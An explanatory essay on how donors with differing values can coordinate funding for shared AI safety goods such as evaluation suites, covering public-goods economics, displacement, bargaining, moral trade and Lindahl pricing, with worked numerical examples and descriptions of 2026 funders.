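# Funding shared AI safety goods among donors with different values

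## Safety goods that several donors want for different reasons

Private donors pay for a good deal of the AI safety work done outside companies and governments, and they often want the same thing even when they disagree about what the work is for. One example is an evaluation suite, a collection of tests and the software to run them, which measures what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Three donors might each want a suite that anyone can use for free. The first fears a catastrophe and wants each new model checked for whether it can help with biological weapons. The second worries about discrimination and wants to know whether a model treats loan applicants differently by race. The third does not trust governments and large companies with powerful AI, and wants outsiders to be able to test a developer's claims without asking permission. Some of the tests would differ, but the code that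 queries the model, the scoring, the record-keeping and the maintenance staff would be the same for all three.

A project like this is a shared good because several donors each value it at least partly, and one donor's benefit does not reduce another's. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes two communities of researchers, organisations and donors. The AI ethics community concentrates on bias and discrimination, transparency, power and inequality. The extreme-risk community concentrates on catastrophes, such as those involving biological weapons, cyber warfare and rogue AI systems, and puts much of its effort into technical work. People in either community may still care about manipulation, misinformation, privacy or independent auditing, and an evaluation suite has a similar purpose to auditing. Campos and Schiff add that these labels oversimplify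 many of the people and organisations they cover.

Even when donors want the same good, they tend to give it too little money if each decides alone, because each can hope that the others will cover the cost. Economists and donors have therefore proposed mechanisms, which are fixed rules that determine funding decisions and payments from what donors report and contribute. Whether donors need a mechanism depends first on the kind of good.

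### Which safety goods are public

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if people who have not paid can be kept from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations, gives an example from international affairs for each of the four combinations. An oil reserve that crosses a border is both rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. Academic journals are a club good because they are excludable but non-rival. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because every catch leaves fewer fish and nobody can fence them off. A stable climate is neither rival nor excludable, so it is a public good.

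Published evaluations are close to a pure public good, like the climate. Blomquist and colleagues say that people can share open-source evaluation tools and testing frameworks widely without any loss of value, although, unlike clean air, these tools have to be made and maintained by people. However, once test questions circulate on the web, developers may train on them, on purpose or by accident, which makes a high score less meaningful. The usual defence is to keep some questions secret, which makes that part of the evaluation excludable, since whoever holds the questions can deny others access.

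Interpretability tools, which help researchers see what goes on inside a model, are non-rival, like any published method. A company can use intellectual property rights to hold one back for a time, but Blomquist and colleagues expect the knowledge to influence practice across the field eventually, partly because AI safety researchers often post preprints and release code. They also point out that better interpretability might enable more sophisticated, riskier AI applications as well as better oversight. A tool is not a shared good for a donor who thinks it does net harm, because nobody can opt out of a public good and she suffers from its release however little she paid towards it.

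Staff time is rival, because an evaluator who spends a day testing one model cannot spend it testing another. Computing power and money are rival too, and Blomquist and colleagues class compute, research funding and specialised talent as both rival and excludable. Private access to a model is excludable, because a developer can let one evaluator examine an unreleased model and refuse another. But two evaluators with access need not get in each other's way much, so access looks more like a club good than a private one.

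An evaluation project uses rival inputs to produce a non-rival good. A dollar spent on its salaries cannot also buy malaria nets or fund a lawsuit. Unlike ordinary users, donors can benefit from the tests without having access to them. A donor who fears catastrophe benefits when a laboratory runs the tests and catches a dangerous model, whether or not she contributed. Even a tool behind a paywall can therefore be non-excludable for donors, so the threat of shutting out those who do not pay has little force here, though it works well enough for satellite television.

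Blomquist and colleagues wrote about states and companies, so applying their work to donors is an inference, though a short one. They also borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, which carries over to donors. Such a group is an actor with the means and motive to supply a public good whatever anyone else does. If every worthwhile AI safety project had a donor like that, there would be little to coordinate.

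### The main donors in 2026

Coefficient Giving may seem at first to qualify. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up the organisation to help give away their fortune. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, Tuna described its research and grant recommendations as shared infrastructure, open to any donors who work from similar principles. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than the couple.

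A $3 million evaluation suite is a small grant for a funder of that size. But Coefficient Giving expects to keep declining many proposals, including good ones, because it wants to prioritize its most important bets. It would have to judge the suite better than the next-best use of the same $3 million, and it may prefer a project that serves one cause very well to a suite that serves three moderately well.

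The donors' aims differ more than their vocabulary does. Coefficient Giving classifies its AI work under global catastrophic risks. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as donors who fund research into whether advanced systems could threaten humanity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) expresses concern about extinction and also names fairness and freedom as crucial to human survival and flourishing. The fund gives its main 2026 grant track a budget of $10–20 million to serve those and many other values.

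Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar, comes from a different tradition. It has promised $500 million over five years. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, its members make grants in democracy, education, culture, labour and security. One reason, according to MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, is that the stakes are "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". The coalition does not list extinction among its priorities. Under security, though, it wants to hold developers to the highest standards on everything from driverless cars to automated credit decisions, which seems hard to do without tests.

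Companies and their founders make up much of the rest. The OpenAI Foundation's model-safety programme supports independent testing and evaluations. The foundation's wider mission is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Its other programmes cover disease research and jobs, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. Schmidt Sciences, a private science funder, offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million in 2026 for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*. OpenAI itself put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project, a joint fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

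The largest sums have not arrived yet. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At the listing price, the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. The company also plans to set aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows yet which causes they will choose.

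Some people in the field would rather not depend on this money. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* argues that safety organisations hold back criticism of Anthropic for fear of losing grants. The Center itself led a public statement against Anthropic just before the listing. The newsletter also calls Anthropic's leadership roughly the sole funder of the field, which looks exaggerated given Coefficient Giving's billion dollars, even allowing for Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. But the concern about independence still holds. A donor who distrusts AI companies may value an evaluation suite less if those companies, or the people they made rich, are paying for it.

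### Disagreements over values, facts and room for money

Two of these donors may turn down the same evaluation project for unrelated reasons, so an onlooker who sees both refusals may wrongly conclude that the donors share an opinion of it.

Donors have different values when they disagree about which outcomes are good, or how much those outcomes matter. A donor who cares only about extinction gets little from even an accurate test for biased lending, and no evidence about the test will change that. A trade can help, because two donors who want different things may each gain by paying for part of a project that serves both.

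Donors with the same values can still disagree about facts. Two donors may fear the same catastrophe but disagree about whether developers would take any notice of a bad test result, or about how soon dangerous systems will arrive. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking reports moving towards earlier dates, mostly because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, and the revenue of AI companies. Someone with the same values who interprets those developments differently could fund other things. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, collected comments from about five people on the chance of a crash in which leading AI companies lose some 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One cited an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether a crash would matter so much for safety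 funding, since money might be worth much less in that world. Evidence could in principle resolve these disputes, and donors who have them would often do better to compare their evidence than to bargain.

The remaining disagreement is about how much more money a project can use. A donor may admire a team and its plan but still decline because she thinks the team already has as much as it can spend well. Her view is a claim about the project's marginal value function, which describes how much good the next dollar does given the money the project already has. For example, two donors might agree on the value of the first $500,000, which pays for the core tests, but disagree about the tenth $500,000, which pays for a second office.

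Such judgements can change quickly. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz describes serving three times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, stating marginal value functions for applicants on a funder's behalf. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications. In 2024 he found plenty, and by 2025 many of the good applicants were growing beyond what the round could support. He attributes this to the applicants and mentions no change in his own values. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. A donor who agreed that benchmarks matter but doubted that an organisation could grow so quickly and stay good would have given less.

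Mowshowitz treats goals and models of the world as separate conditions in his advice, recommending the organisations he trusts most to readers who share both with the organisation. Most funding mechanisms instead ask each donor for a single figure, the project's worth to her in dollars, which combines what she cares about, what she believes will happen and how much she thinks the money will achieve. The figure may also reflect her tactics, because a donor who hopes somebody else will pay can claim to doubt the evidence or the budget, and nobody can easily prove that she doesn't.

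### A suite that costs $3.0 million

To compare the mechanisms, suppose the evaluation suite costs $3.0 million in all, including upkeep. It is worth $1.8 million to donor A, who fears catastrophe, $1.0 million to donor B, who worries about discrimination, and $0.8 million to donor C, who worries about abuse of power. This means that A would give up at most $1.8 million of her other grants to have the suite. The figure doesn't measure how deeply she cares, since a donor with excellent alternatives will give up little for a project she thinks is important. For simplicity, suppose also that half a suite is no use to anyone and that no donor minds who else is paying.

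Together the three donors value the suite at $3.6 million, which is $0.6 million more than it costs. None of them would buy it alone, because it costs $3.0 million and even A, who values it most, values it at only $1.8 million. No pair would buy it either, because A and B together value it at $2.8 million, A and C at $2.6 million, and B and C at $1.8 million.

The donors can fund the suite in a way that benefits all three. If A pays $1.6 million, B $0.8 million and C $0.6 million, they cover the full cost and each is $0.2 million better off. An allocation is efficient when no change could make one donor better off without making another worse off, so going without the suite is inefficient. The payments also satisfy budget balance, which means that the money collected equals the cost of what the mechanism funds.

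Equal shares of $1.0 million would also balance the budget, but C would pay $1.0 million for something worth $0.8 million to her. That violates voluntary participation, the condition that no donor ends up worse off than by staying out. C would decline to contribute, and the suite would not be funded.

Finding payments that work requires knowing the three values, which only the donors can supply. A mechanism is truthful, or strategyproof, if no donor can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Many natural rules are not truthful. Suppose donors who state lower values pay less. C can then claim that the suite is worth only $0.2 million to her. The stated values still add up to exactly $3.0 million, so the suite goes ahead and C pays less than if she had been honest. But if A or B also understates her value, even slightly, the total falls below $3.0 million and nobody gets the suite.

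## Donors who act separately: waiting, displacement and bargaining

The $3.0 million suite was all or nothing. Most safety work is more flexible, since a team can write fifty tests or five hundred, and can usually find a use for one more engineer. Suppose, then, that the three donors can buy any amount G of evaluation work, in millions of dollars, and that a budget of G is worth 1.8 ln G to donor A, 1.0 ln G to B and 0.8 ln G to C. These values are again in millions of dollars of the donors' other grants. The natural logarithm, ln, rises steeply at first and then flattens, so each extra dollar does less good than the last. (The formula puts the value of a $1 million budget at zero, but only the differences between budgets matter.)

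### How much the donors buy

At a budget of G, one more dollar is worth 1.8/G dollars to A, 1.0/G to B and 0.8/G to C, because the slope of ln G is 1/G. A gives until the next dollar is worth exactly a dollar to her, which happens when G reaches 1.8. Alone, B would have stopped at 1.0 and C at 0.8. Once A has given $1.8 million, another dollar is worth 56 cents to B and 44 cents to C, so neither gives anything. This is the private-provision equilibrium, in which no donor wants to change her gift, given what the others give.

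The equilibrium is inefficient. At $1.8 million, the next dollar is worth $2 to the three donors together, but A counts only the $1 that she gets herself. The group does best if the budget grows until the donors' combined value for the next dollar, 3.6/G, falls to $1. That happens at $3.6 million, twice what A pays for alone.

Economists call the rule behind this calculation Samuelson's condition. At the efficient amount of a public good, the marginal benefits to all consumers add up to the marginal cost, as the textbook chapter *Public goods* explains. With a private good, each buyer's own marginal benefit has to equal that cost. Paul Samuelson set out his theory in 1954, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009), though he traced it to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

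Acting separately costs the three donors about $0.70 million in forgone net gains. Doubling the budget from $1.8 million to $3.6 million adds about 0.69 to ln G, which is worth $1.25 million to A, $0.69 million to B and $0.55 million to C. Together they would gain $2.50 million from an extra $1.80 million. A won't pay the $1.80 million herself for a gain of $1.25 million. If she paid $0.9 million of it, B $0.5 million and C $0.4 million, all three would be better off, but B and C would each rather let the other two pay.

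### Displacement

Suppose B gives $0.3 million anyway, out of goodwill. A still wants a total of $1.8 million, so she now gives $1.5 million and puts the $0.3 million she saves into other grants. The project is no bigger than before, and B has in effect paid for A's other grants, which B may think are worthless. This is called displacement, or funging. Here it is complete, so B would have to give more than $1.8 million before the project gained anything.

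*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) contains the best-known result about displacement, which is that a small redistribution of wealth among the people who contribute to a public good leaves the amount of the good unchanged. Suppose two donors have $6 million each. Each cares equally about a shared project and her own other grants, with logarithmic returns to both, so she gives until the project's total budget equals what she has left. In equilibrium each gives $2 million, so the project has $4 million and each donor has $4 million for her other grants. If $1 million then moves from the first donor to the second, the first gives $1 million and the second gives $3 million. The project still has $4 million, and each donor still has $4 million for her other grants.

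Neutrality requires that money moves only between contributors and that all of them remain contributors, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. If $3 million moves from the first donor to the second, the first has only $3 million left and stops giving. The second then has $9 million and gives half, so the project's budget rises to $4.5 million. The budgets before and after the transfer are both below $6 million, the efficient amount by Samuelson's condition.

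Taxes on the donors have the same effect as transfers between them. If a government took $1 million from each donor in the first example and spent it on the project, each would cut her own gift by $1 million, and the project's total funding would not change. In their *Guest editor's introduction* to a journal issue celebrating the 1986 paper, Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) list this among the results that startled economists at the time. A joint fund that collects from existing donors and spends on projects they already support could displace their gifts in the same way.

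Real donors do not behave quite as the pure model predicts. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in this model the fraction of people who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows, which is nothing like real charity. He concluded that the model has little if any predictive power unless it includes other motives for giving. Bernheim (1986) also thought that economists had to look again at why people give, because assuming that they care about their gifts only for what these add to the total has untenable implications. Barbieri and Malueg found that private information changes the results too, and that displacement can then be less than one for one, exactly one for one, or more.

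Large AI safety funders are probably closer to the pure model than the average giver. Someone who gives $50 to a hospital may enjoy having helped and never ask what others gave. A foundation whose staff compare each grant with the next-best use of the money will notice when somebody else has already paid for the work.

### The giver's dilemma

In the logarithmic example, everyone can work out that A will pay, because she values the project most. It is harder to predict who will pay when two donors would each fund the whole project if the other did not. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this the "giver's dilemma" in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (Karnofsky, 2014). Alice and Bob both want to support a charity that can use a certain sum, and each is willing to give all of it. If Alice learns that Bob is going to give, her best response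 is to give her money to something else. Bob is in the same position, so neither has a reason to be honest about plans or preferences, and each has a reason to wait.

Suppose an interpretability tool needs $2.0 million, and donors A and B can each afford it. A values a dollar to the tool as much as $3.00 to her second choice, biosecurity research. B values it as much as $2.50 to his second choice, a lawsuit over biased lending. Neither values the other's second choice. If neither pays for the tool, neither gains anything. If A pays, she gains the equivalent of $6.0 million and gives up $2.0 million, a net gain of $4.0 million, while B gains the equivalent of $5.0 million without paying. If B pays, his net gain is $3.0 million and A gains $6.0 million.

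Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. Here A would rather pay than lose the tool, but she hopes B will pay first, and while they both wait the developers may take other jobs. *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how each donor may instead give to a second choice straight away, assuming that the other will fund the favourite, which then gets nothing.

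Karnofsky's ideal answer for Alice and Bob was to be honest and pay half each. GiveWell soon faced a harder case, when a donor privately told its staff of a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought the charity should get at most $6.3 million, while the donor, whose values were slightly different, preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell allowed for the gift in its recommendations, the charity would end up with $6.3 million, the same as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had said nothing until the end of the giving season, the charity would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two amounts, at $6.8 million.

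GiveWell then offered similar terms to other donors in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma" – part II*. Any donor who disagreed with a charity's maximum could say so, and GiveWell would raise the maximum by half of that donor's gift once it had verified the size. When a charity is at its maximum, a donor who accepts the offer therefore adds 50 cents to its budget for each dollar she gives, whereas a donor who waits until GiveWell has distributed its money adds the full dollar. GiveWell expected some donors to wait or to keep quiet but thought there would be few, partly because its later targets would take account of their gifts anyway. It does not mention that a donor who agrees with the maximum can claim to disagree, and so protect half of her gift from displacement.

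### Rules of thumb for sharing a gap

In 2016 Karnofsky discussed these problems with S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*, cover several ways a large funder can respond to smaller ones. The large funder was Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, which GiveWell advised.

Good Ventures could let displacement happen by waiting for individuals to give and then filling any remaining gaps. Every charity would reach its target, but individuals would have little reason to give to those charities and might turn to less effective ones. Ali thought this might not matter for a couple of years. He said that people in experiments also take time to respond to new incentives, but gradually move towards the equilibrium.

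Matching has the opposite effect on incentives, because a gift brings in more money from the large funder. The drawback for Good Ventures was that individuals who might not share its preferences would steer its money. Ali added that economists had not settled whether some people give half as much as they otherwise would when their gifts are matched.

In 2015, GiveWell had used a third approach, which it called splitting. The large funder works out its fair share of a charity's funding gap, pays only that share, and leaves the rest to others. Ali had not come across the idea before but thought it defensible. Because the large funder moves first, the others know how much remains, and nobody has to negotiate with thousands of people. But if the others don't give enough, the large funder has to either leave a good charity short of money or break its commitment to pay only its share.

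Splitting also prevents less displacement than it appears to if the unfilled gap carries over to the next year. Suppose a charity needs $1.0 million, the large funder pays half, and a small donor adds $0.1 million. This year the charity is $0.1 million better off. But if the remaining $0.4 million becomes part of next year's gap, the large funder will pay half of $0.4 million instead of half of $0.5 million, so the small donor has displaced $50,000. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016), on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, makes this objection. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objects instead that splitting treats smaller donors as opponents before they have done anything to deserve it.

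Under the 1/n rule, each of n donors who cannot talk to one another pays 1/n of the cost. If everybody follows the rule, the project gets exactly what it needs. However, donors have to agree on who counts towards n and on the size of the funding gap. Each donor's share also doesn't depend on how much they want the project. If A, B and C split the efficient $3.6 million equally, each pays $1.2 million. A then pays $0.6 million less than in the equilibrium where A paid for everything, and gets a project twice the size. B and C would refuse, because the improvement is worth only $0.69 million to B and $0.55 million to C.

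The notes also describe a compromise between splitting and filling every gap. Good Ventures would first pay half of a charity's gap, then wait for individuals to give, and then fill half of what was left. If individuals give d towards a gap of X, the charity gets 0.5X from the first payment, d from individuals and 0.5(0.5X − d) from the second payment, for a total of 0.75X + 0.5d. Each dollar from an individual therefore adds 50 cents to the charity's total, much as in GiveWell's deal with its disagreeing donor. Another version guarantees the charity at least 80% of its gap, which creates quite different incentives. Individuals' gifts displace Good Ventures' money dollar for dollar until they fill 30% of the gap, and gifts beyond that displace nothing.

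Reviewing the notes before publication, Ali commented that economists who design mechanisms have mostly worried about private information. They can set coordination aside because they assume the designer can give everyone instructions that each person has an incentive to follow. He knew of no work on GiveWell's problem.

### One dominant funder

A small donor in AI safety faces a version of this problem with Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures and spends far more than she does. If Coefficient Giving would have funded a project anyway, her gift may only free its money for something else. If it would not have funded the project, she may wonder whether its staff know something she doesn't.

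Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that outside donors are in a better position than this suggests. It says that when outside donors ask for advice, it can typically recommend grants that it believes are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the last ones that Good Ventures thinks worth making.

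Open Philanthropy gives four reasons why AI safety needs more donors. First, Good Ventures declines some excellent opportunities, and certain conservative groups that work on AI policy may be a poor fit for it. Second, many organisations, especially in policy, need a mix of funders. A right-of-centre group gains from having right-of-centre donors, and many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Third, when a field has one main funder, that funder's blind spots affect the whole field. Open Philanthropy admits that it was slow to see that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work, and was glad that a smaller fund had already made some grants there. Fourth, AI safety as a whole has too little money. Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety.

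Only two of these reasons support the ratio: Good Ventures won't make some grants, and some organisations need a second source of money. If the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' marginal grants are valuable too, so the shortage does not explain why an outsider's grants would be better. Blind spots are a good reason to want other funders, but they are hard to include in an estimate because Coefficient Giving can't recommend a grant whose merits it has failed to see.

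An organisation that takes no more than half of its money from Good Ventures can accept another dollar from it only when somebody else gives one too. Open Philanthropy describes this as an implicit match, in which an outsider's dollar unlocks about a dollar from Good Ventures. (Sometimes it has offered a formal match as well.) Good Ventures would otherwise have spent the unlocked dollar on something else. Suppose the organisation's work is k times as good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outsider's dollar brings two dollars to the organisation and takes one from the marginal grant, so it does 2k − 1 times as much good as a marginal dollar. If k is 1, the match adds nothing. The claimed range of 2 to 5 requires only that k be between 1.5 and 3.

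Coefficient Giving has an interest in donors believing this claim, because it wants more money in the field. It also advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and offers its services to anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year. It provides no list of grants or calculation to support the figure, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. But it also admits that its main funder's marginal grants are worse than what others could fund, and it recommends independent funds and advisers by name. It made the claim in October 2025, before its own spending rose sharply in 2026. That increase may have used up some of the opportunities it had in mind or lowered the standard for a marginal grant.

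Even if the figure is right, the advice does little for shared goods. An outside donor who wants her money to make a difference does better to fund a project that Good Ventures won't fund than a suite that it would fund anyway. If every outsider reasons this way, the suite gets only what the dominant funder will pay for alone. In the logarithmic example, the donors together would gain from a budget of $3.6 million, but the budget stays at $1.8 million. To raise more, the donors have to make an agreement.

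### Splitting a gap by bargaining

In *Donor coordination under simplifying assumptions*, a short piece from 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Zachary Leather work out what two donors might agree on. They assume that the donors share a first choice, differ on their second, and agree on how much money the shared project can use. They then apply the Nash bargaining solution, which is the agreement that maximises the product of the two donors' gains relative to the disagreement point, the outcome if they fail to agree.

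The answer depends on a number called t, which measures how strongly each donor prefers the shared project. For donor A, t is her preference for the shared project over B's second choice, divided by her preference for her own second choice over B's. If a dollar to B's second choice is worth 0 to her and a dollar to her own second choice is worth 1, t is what a dollar to the shared project is worth to her. For the interpretability tool, tA is 3 and tB is 2.5.

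Suppose A pays a share s of the gap and B pays the rest. The disagreement point is that neither gives anything to the tool and both fund their second choices. Per dollar of the gap, an agreement then brings A a gain of tA − s, because the tool is worth tA to her and costs her s. B's gain is tB − (1 − s). The sum of the two gains is the same whatever s is, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Setting tA − s equal to tB − 1 + s gives

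s = (1 + tA − tB) / 2.

With tA = 3 and tB = 2.5, A pays three-quarters of the $2.0 million, or $1.5 million, and B pays $0.5 million. A's gain is 6.0 − 1.5 = $4.5 million, and B's is 5.0 − 0.5 = $4.5 million, each in terms of the donor's own second choice. A pays more because she wants the tool more. If one donor can't afford the whole gap, the other first covers the part that donor can't afford, and the formula divides the remainder.

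If A claims that tA is only 2, the formula gives her a share of one quarter, so she pays $0.5 million and B pays $1.5 million. Her true gain rises from $4.5 million to $5.5 million, and B's falls to $3.5 million. If she claims 1.5, she pays nothing. In the $3.0 million example of the suite, a donor who understated her value risked losing the project. A does not run that risk here, provided she still says that the tool is her first choice, because the size of the gap is fixed and the formula only divides it between the donors. B can do the same. If both claim a t of just over 1, they each pay half, which was Karnofsky's answer for Alice and Bob, and nobody can infer what they want from the numbers they report.

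A donor can also lower her t by understating how much she values the other donor's alternative project, which is harder to catch and doesn't require her to say anything false about the tool. Suppose a dollar to the tool is worth 3 to A, a dollar to biosecurity 1, and a dollar to B's lawsuit 0.8. Her true t is (3 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 11, and against B's 2.5 she should pay the whole $2.0 million, which is reasonable because she loses little when B spends his money on the lawsuit. If she pretends that the lawsuit is worthless to her, her t drops to 3 and her bill to $1.5 million.

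The disagreement point matters as much as t. Cotton-Barratt and Leather note that when tA exceeds tB by more than 1, the formula gives A a share above 100%, so she would pay for the whole tool and then pay B something extra. She would do better to fund the tool alone without bargaining, so they cap her share at 100% and, in the opposite case, set it to zero.

But the same objection applies, less obviously, below the cap. In the giver's dilemma each donor would rather pay for everything than lose the tool, so neither can credibly threaten to walk away. Suppose instead that if talks fail there is a chance p that both donors hold out until the project collapses, and that otherwise either of them is equally likely to give in and pay. The same method then gives

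s = (1 + p(tA − tB)) / 2.

If p is 1, this is the original formula. If p is 0.2, A pays $1.1 million instead of $1.5 million, and falsely claiming that tA is 2 saves her $0.2 million instead of $1.0 million. As p approaches zero, the split approaches half each, whatever the donors claim. So a donor has more to gain from convincing the other that she would let the project die than from misreporting her t. There is no single correct disagreement point. Faias and colleagues report that economic models of household bargaining sometimes use the private-provision equilibrium itself as the threat. For A, B and C, that would mean starting from A's $1.8 million.

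Cotton-Barratt and Leather call their work preliminary, and Leather did most of it in a week of an internship. They limit it to two donors because the mathematics is harder with more, though the Nash product extends to any number and can serve as a rule for dividing pooled donations. A third donor, C, can also wait while A and B settle the matter, or two of the three can make a deal that excludes the other. Donors also often disagree about the size of the gap, as GiveWell and its $1 million donor did.

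### Moral trade

So far the donors have bargained only over who pays for one project. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes a wider set of deals, made possible by people's different moral views. In one example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher the same amount to a gun-control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like.

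Such deals can work even when the donors disagree a fair amount. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, the two could redirect $1,000 each and he could still give $9,000 to gun control. They could also disagree about the facts, with each believing that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then see the original pair of gifts as worth a net $500 to their own side, and should accept the trade if a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their campaign.

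AI safety donors can trade even when their projects don't conflict. Suppose two donors each value a dollar spent on a shared project 60% as much as a dollar spent on their own favourite, and neither cares about the other's favourite. Neither will fund the shared project alone. But if both switch a dollar to it, each gives up a dollar of spending on her favourite and gets two dollars of shared spending, which are worth $1.20 to her. The trade works whenever both donors consider the shared project more than half as good as their favourites. With three such donors, the threshold is a third.

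Donors can also compensate each other through other projects. Ord considers two people who would achieve more by working on one project together, although each slightly prefers to work alone on their own project. The one whose project they choose can compensate the other by moving some donations to a charity that the other prefers. Similarly, instead of splitting the cost of the $3.0 million suite as in the last section, A could pay all of it, while B and C put their shares of $0.8 million and $0.6 million into grants that A would otherwise have made. Each donor ends up in the same position as under the split, but the suite has only one funder. That might suit a developer who can't take money from B for political reasons. However, B's trustees may find it much easier to approve a grant for evaluations than one for biosecurity research that they don't care about.

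Some evidence suggests that people will accept moral trades. Pelc (2025) found openness to them even on morally fraught issues, though it varied with people's religiosity and style of moral reasoning, and concluded that the design of the exchange matters. Organised markets have been less successful. Ord describes Repledge, a website meant to let Republican and Democratic donors cancel out their gifts before the 2012 American election and send the money to charity instead. It closed before arranging any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

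Ord sees a lack of trust as the main practical obstacle, and it takes two forms. The first is a lack of factual trust, which is confidence that the other side will do what it promised. Donors can do much to build this trust with receipts, repeated deals, or money in escrow that a party loses if it breaks the agreement. Ord points out that people who judge acts purely by their consequences particularly need such arrangements, because without enforcement or a reputation to protect, under most versions of their theory they should break the deal once the other side has paid.

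Counterfactual trust is harder to establish. A has to believe that B would not have funded the evaluation suite without the deal. Contracts don't help, because no court can check what B would have done, and even B may not know. Ord thinks the problem is smallest over short periods, up to a year or so, and between friends or people of known character. A few large funders who see one another's grants every year might have this trust, but someone with newly acquired wealth has no record of giving from which others could judge what she would have done. As when A understated t, a donor gains by seeming less interested in the shared project than she is.

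Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Ord's example is a man who thinks that animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. An AI donor might similarly announce a grant for a project that others consider dangerous, such as releasing a tool that makes models more capable, and then wait for offers to cancel it. Ord treats this as a perverse incentive and doesn't discuss outright threats, but the two are similar because in both cases the donor makes the disagreement point worse for the others so that they will pay to avoid it.

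Ord expects perverse incentives to reduce the gains from moral trade without making things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did harm. This seems too optimistic for threats. A donor who is threatened may do better to pay, even though all donors would be safer if none ever paid. Donors could refuse to pay anyone to drop a plan made only for bargaining, but they would first have to know what the other donor would have done if nobody had been willing to trade.

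## Charging each donor by stated value

Bargaining gets harder with each extra donor, and it favors whoever seems most willing to let the project go unfunded. Donors could instead agree in advance on a rule that calculates everyone's payment from the values they state. Under the oldest such rule, donors who state higher values pay more.

### Lindahl pricing

In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging each person a personal price for a public good. The prices add up to the cost of the good, and at the right prices everyone wants the same amount. In the logarithmic example from the last section, donor A would pay 50 cents of each dollar of evaluation work, B about 28 cents and C about 22 cents. At those prices all three want a budget of $3.6 million, which is the efficient amount. *Lindahl pricing, three ways* (Chan and Dinelli, 2021) describes three equivalent ways to put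 the idea into practice, including personalised prices with matching transfers. With matching transfers in our example, each dollar from A would bring in 56 cents from B and 44 cents from C.

Each donor wants the all-or-nothing suite as long as she pays less than it is worth to her, so many sets of prices would work. The simplest convention is to charge in proportion to stated value. The suite costs $3.0 million and the donors value it at $3.6 million in total, so each pays about 83 cents per dollar of value. A pays $1.50 million, B $0.83 million and C $0.67 million.

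Anich and Van Essen (2025) note in *Just Lindahl Taxation* that the Lindahl allocation is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than they would be with no public good at all, but can easily offend people's sense of economic justice. Donors may also have a better alternative than paying their Lindahl share. In the logarithmic example, the Lindahl payments are $1.8 million for A, $1.0 million for B and $0.8 million for C. A pays the same as she would have paid alone and gets twice the budget. B and C pay more than the extra work is worth to them, so they would rather let A pay for the smaller budget.

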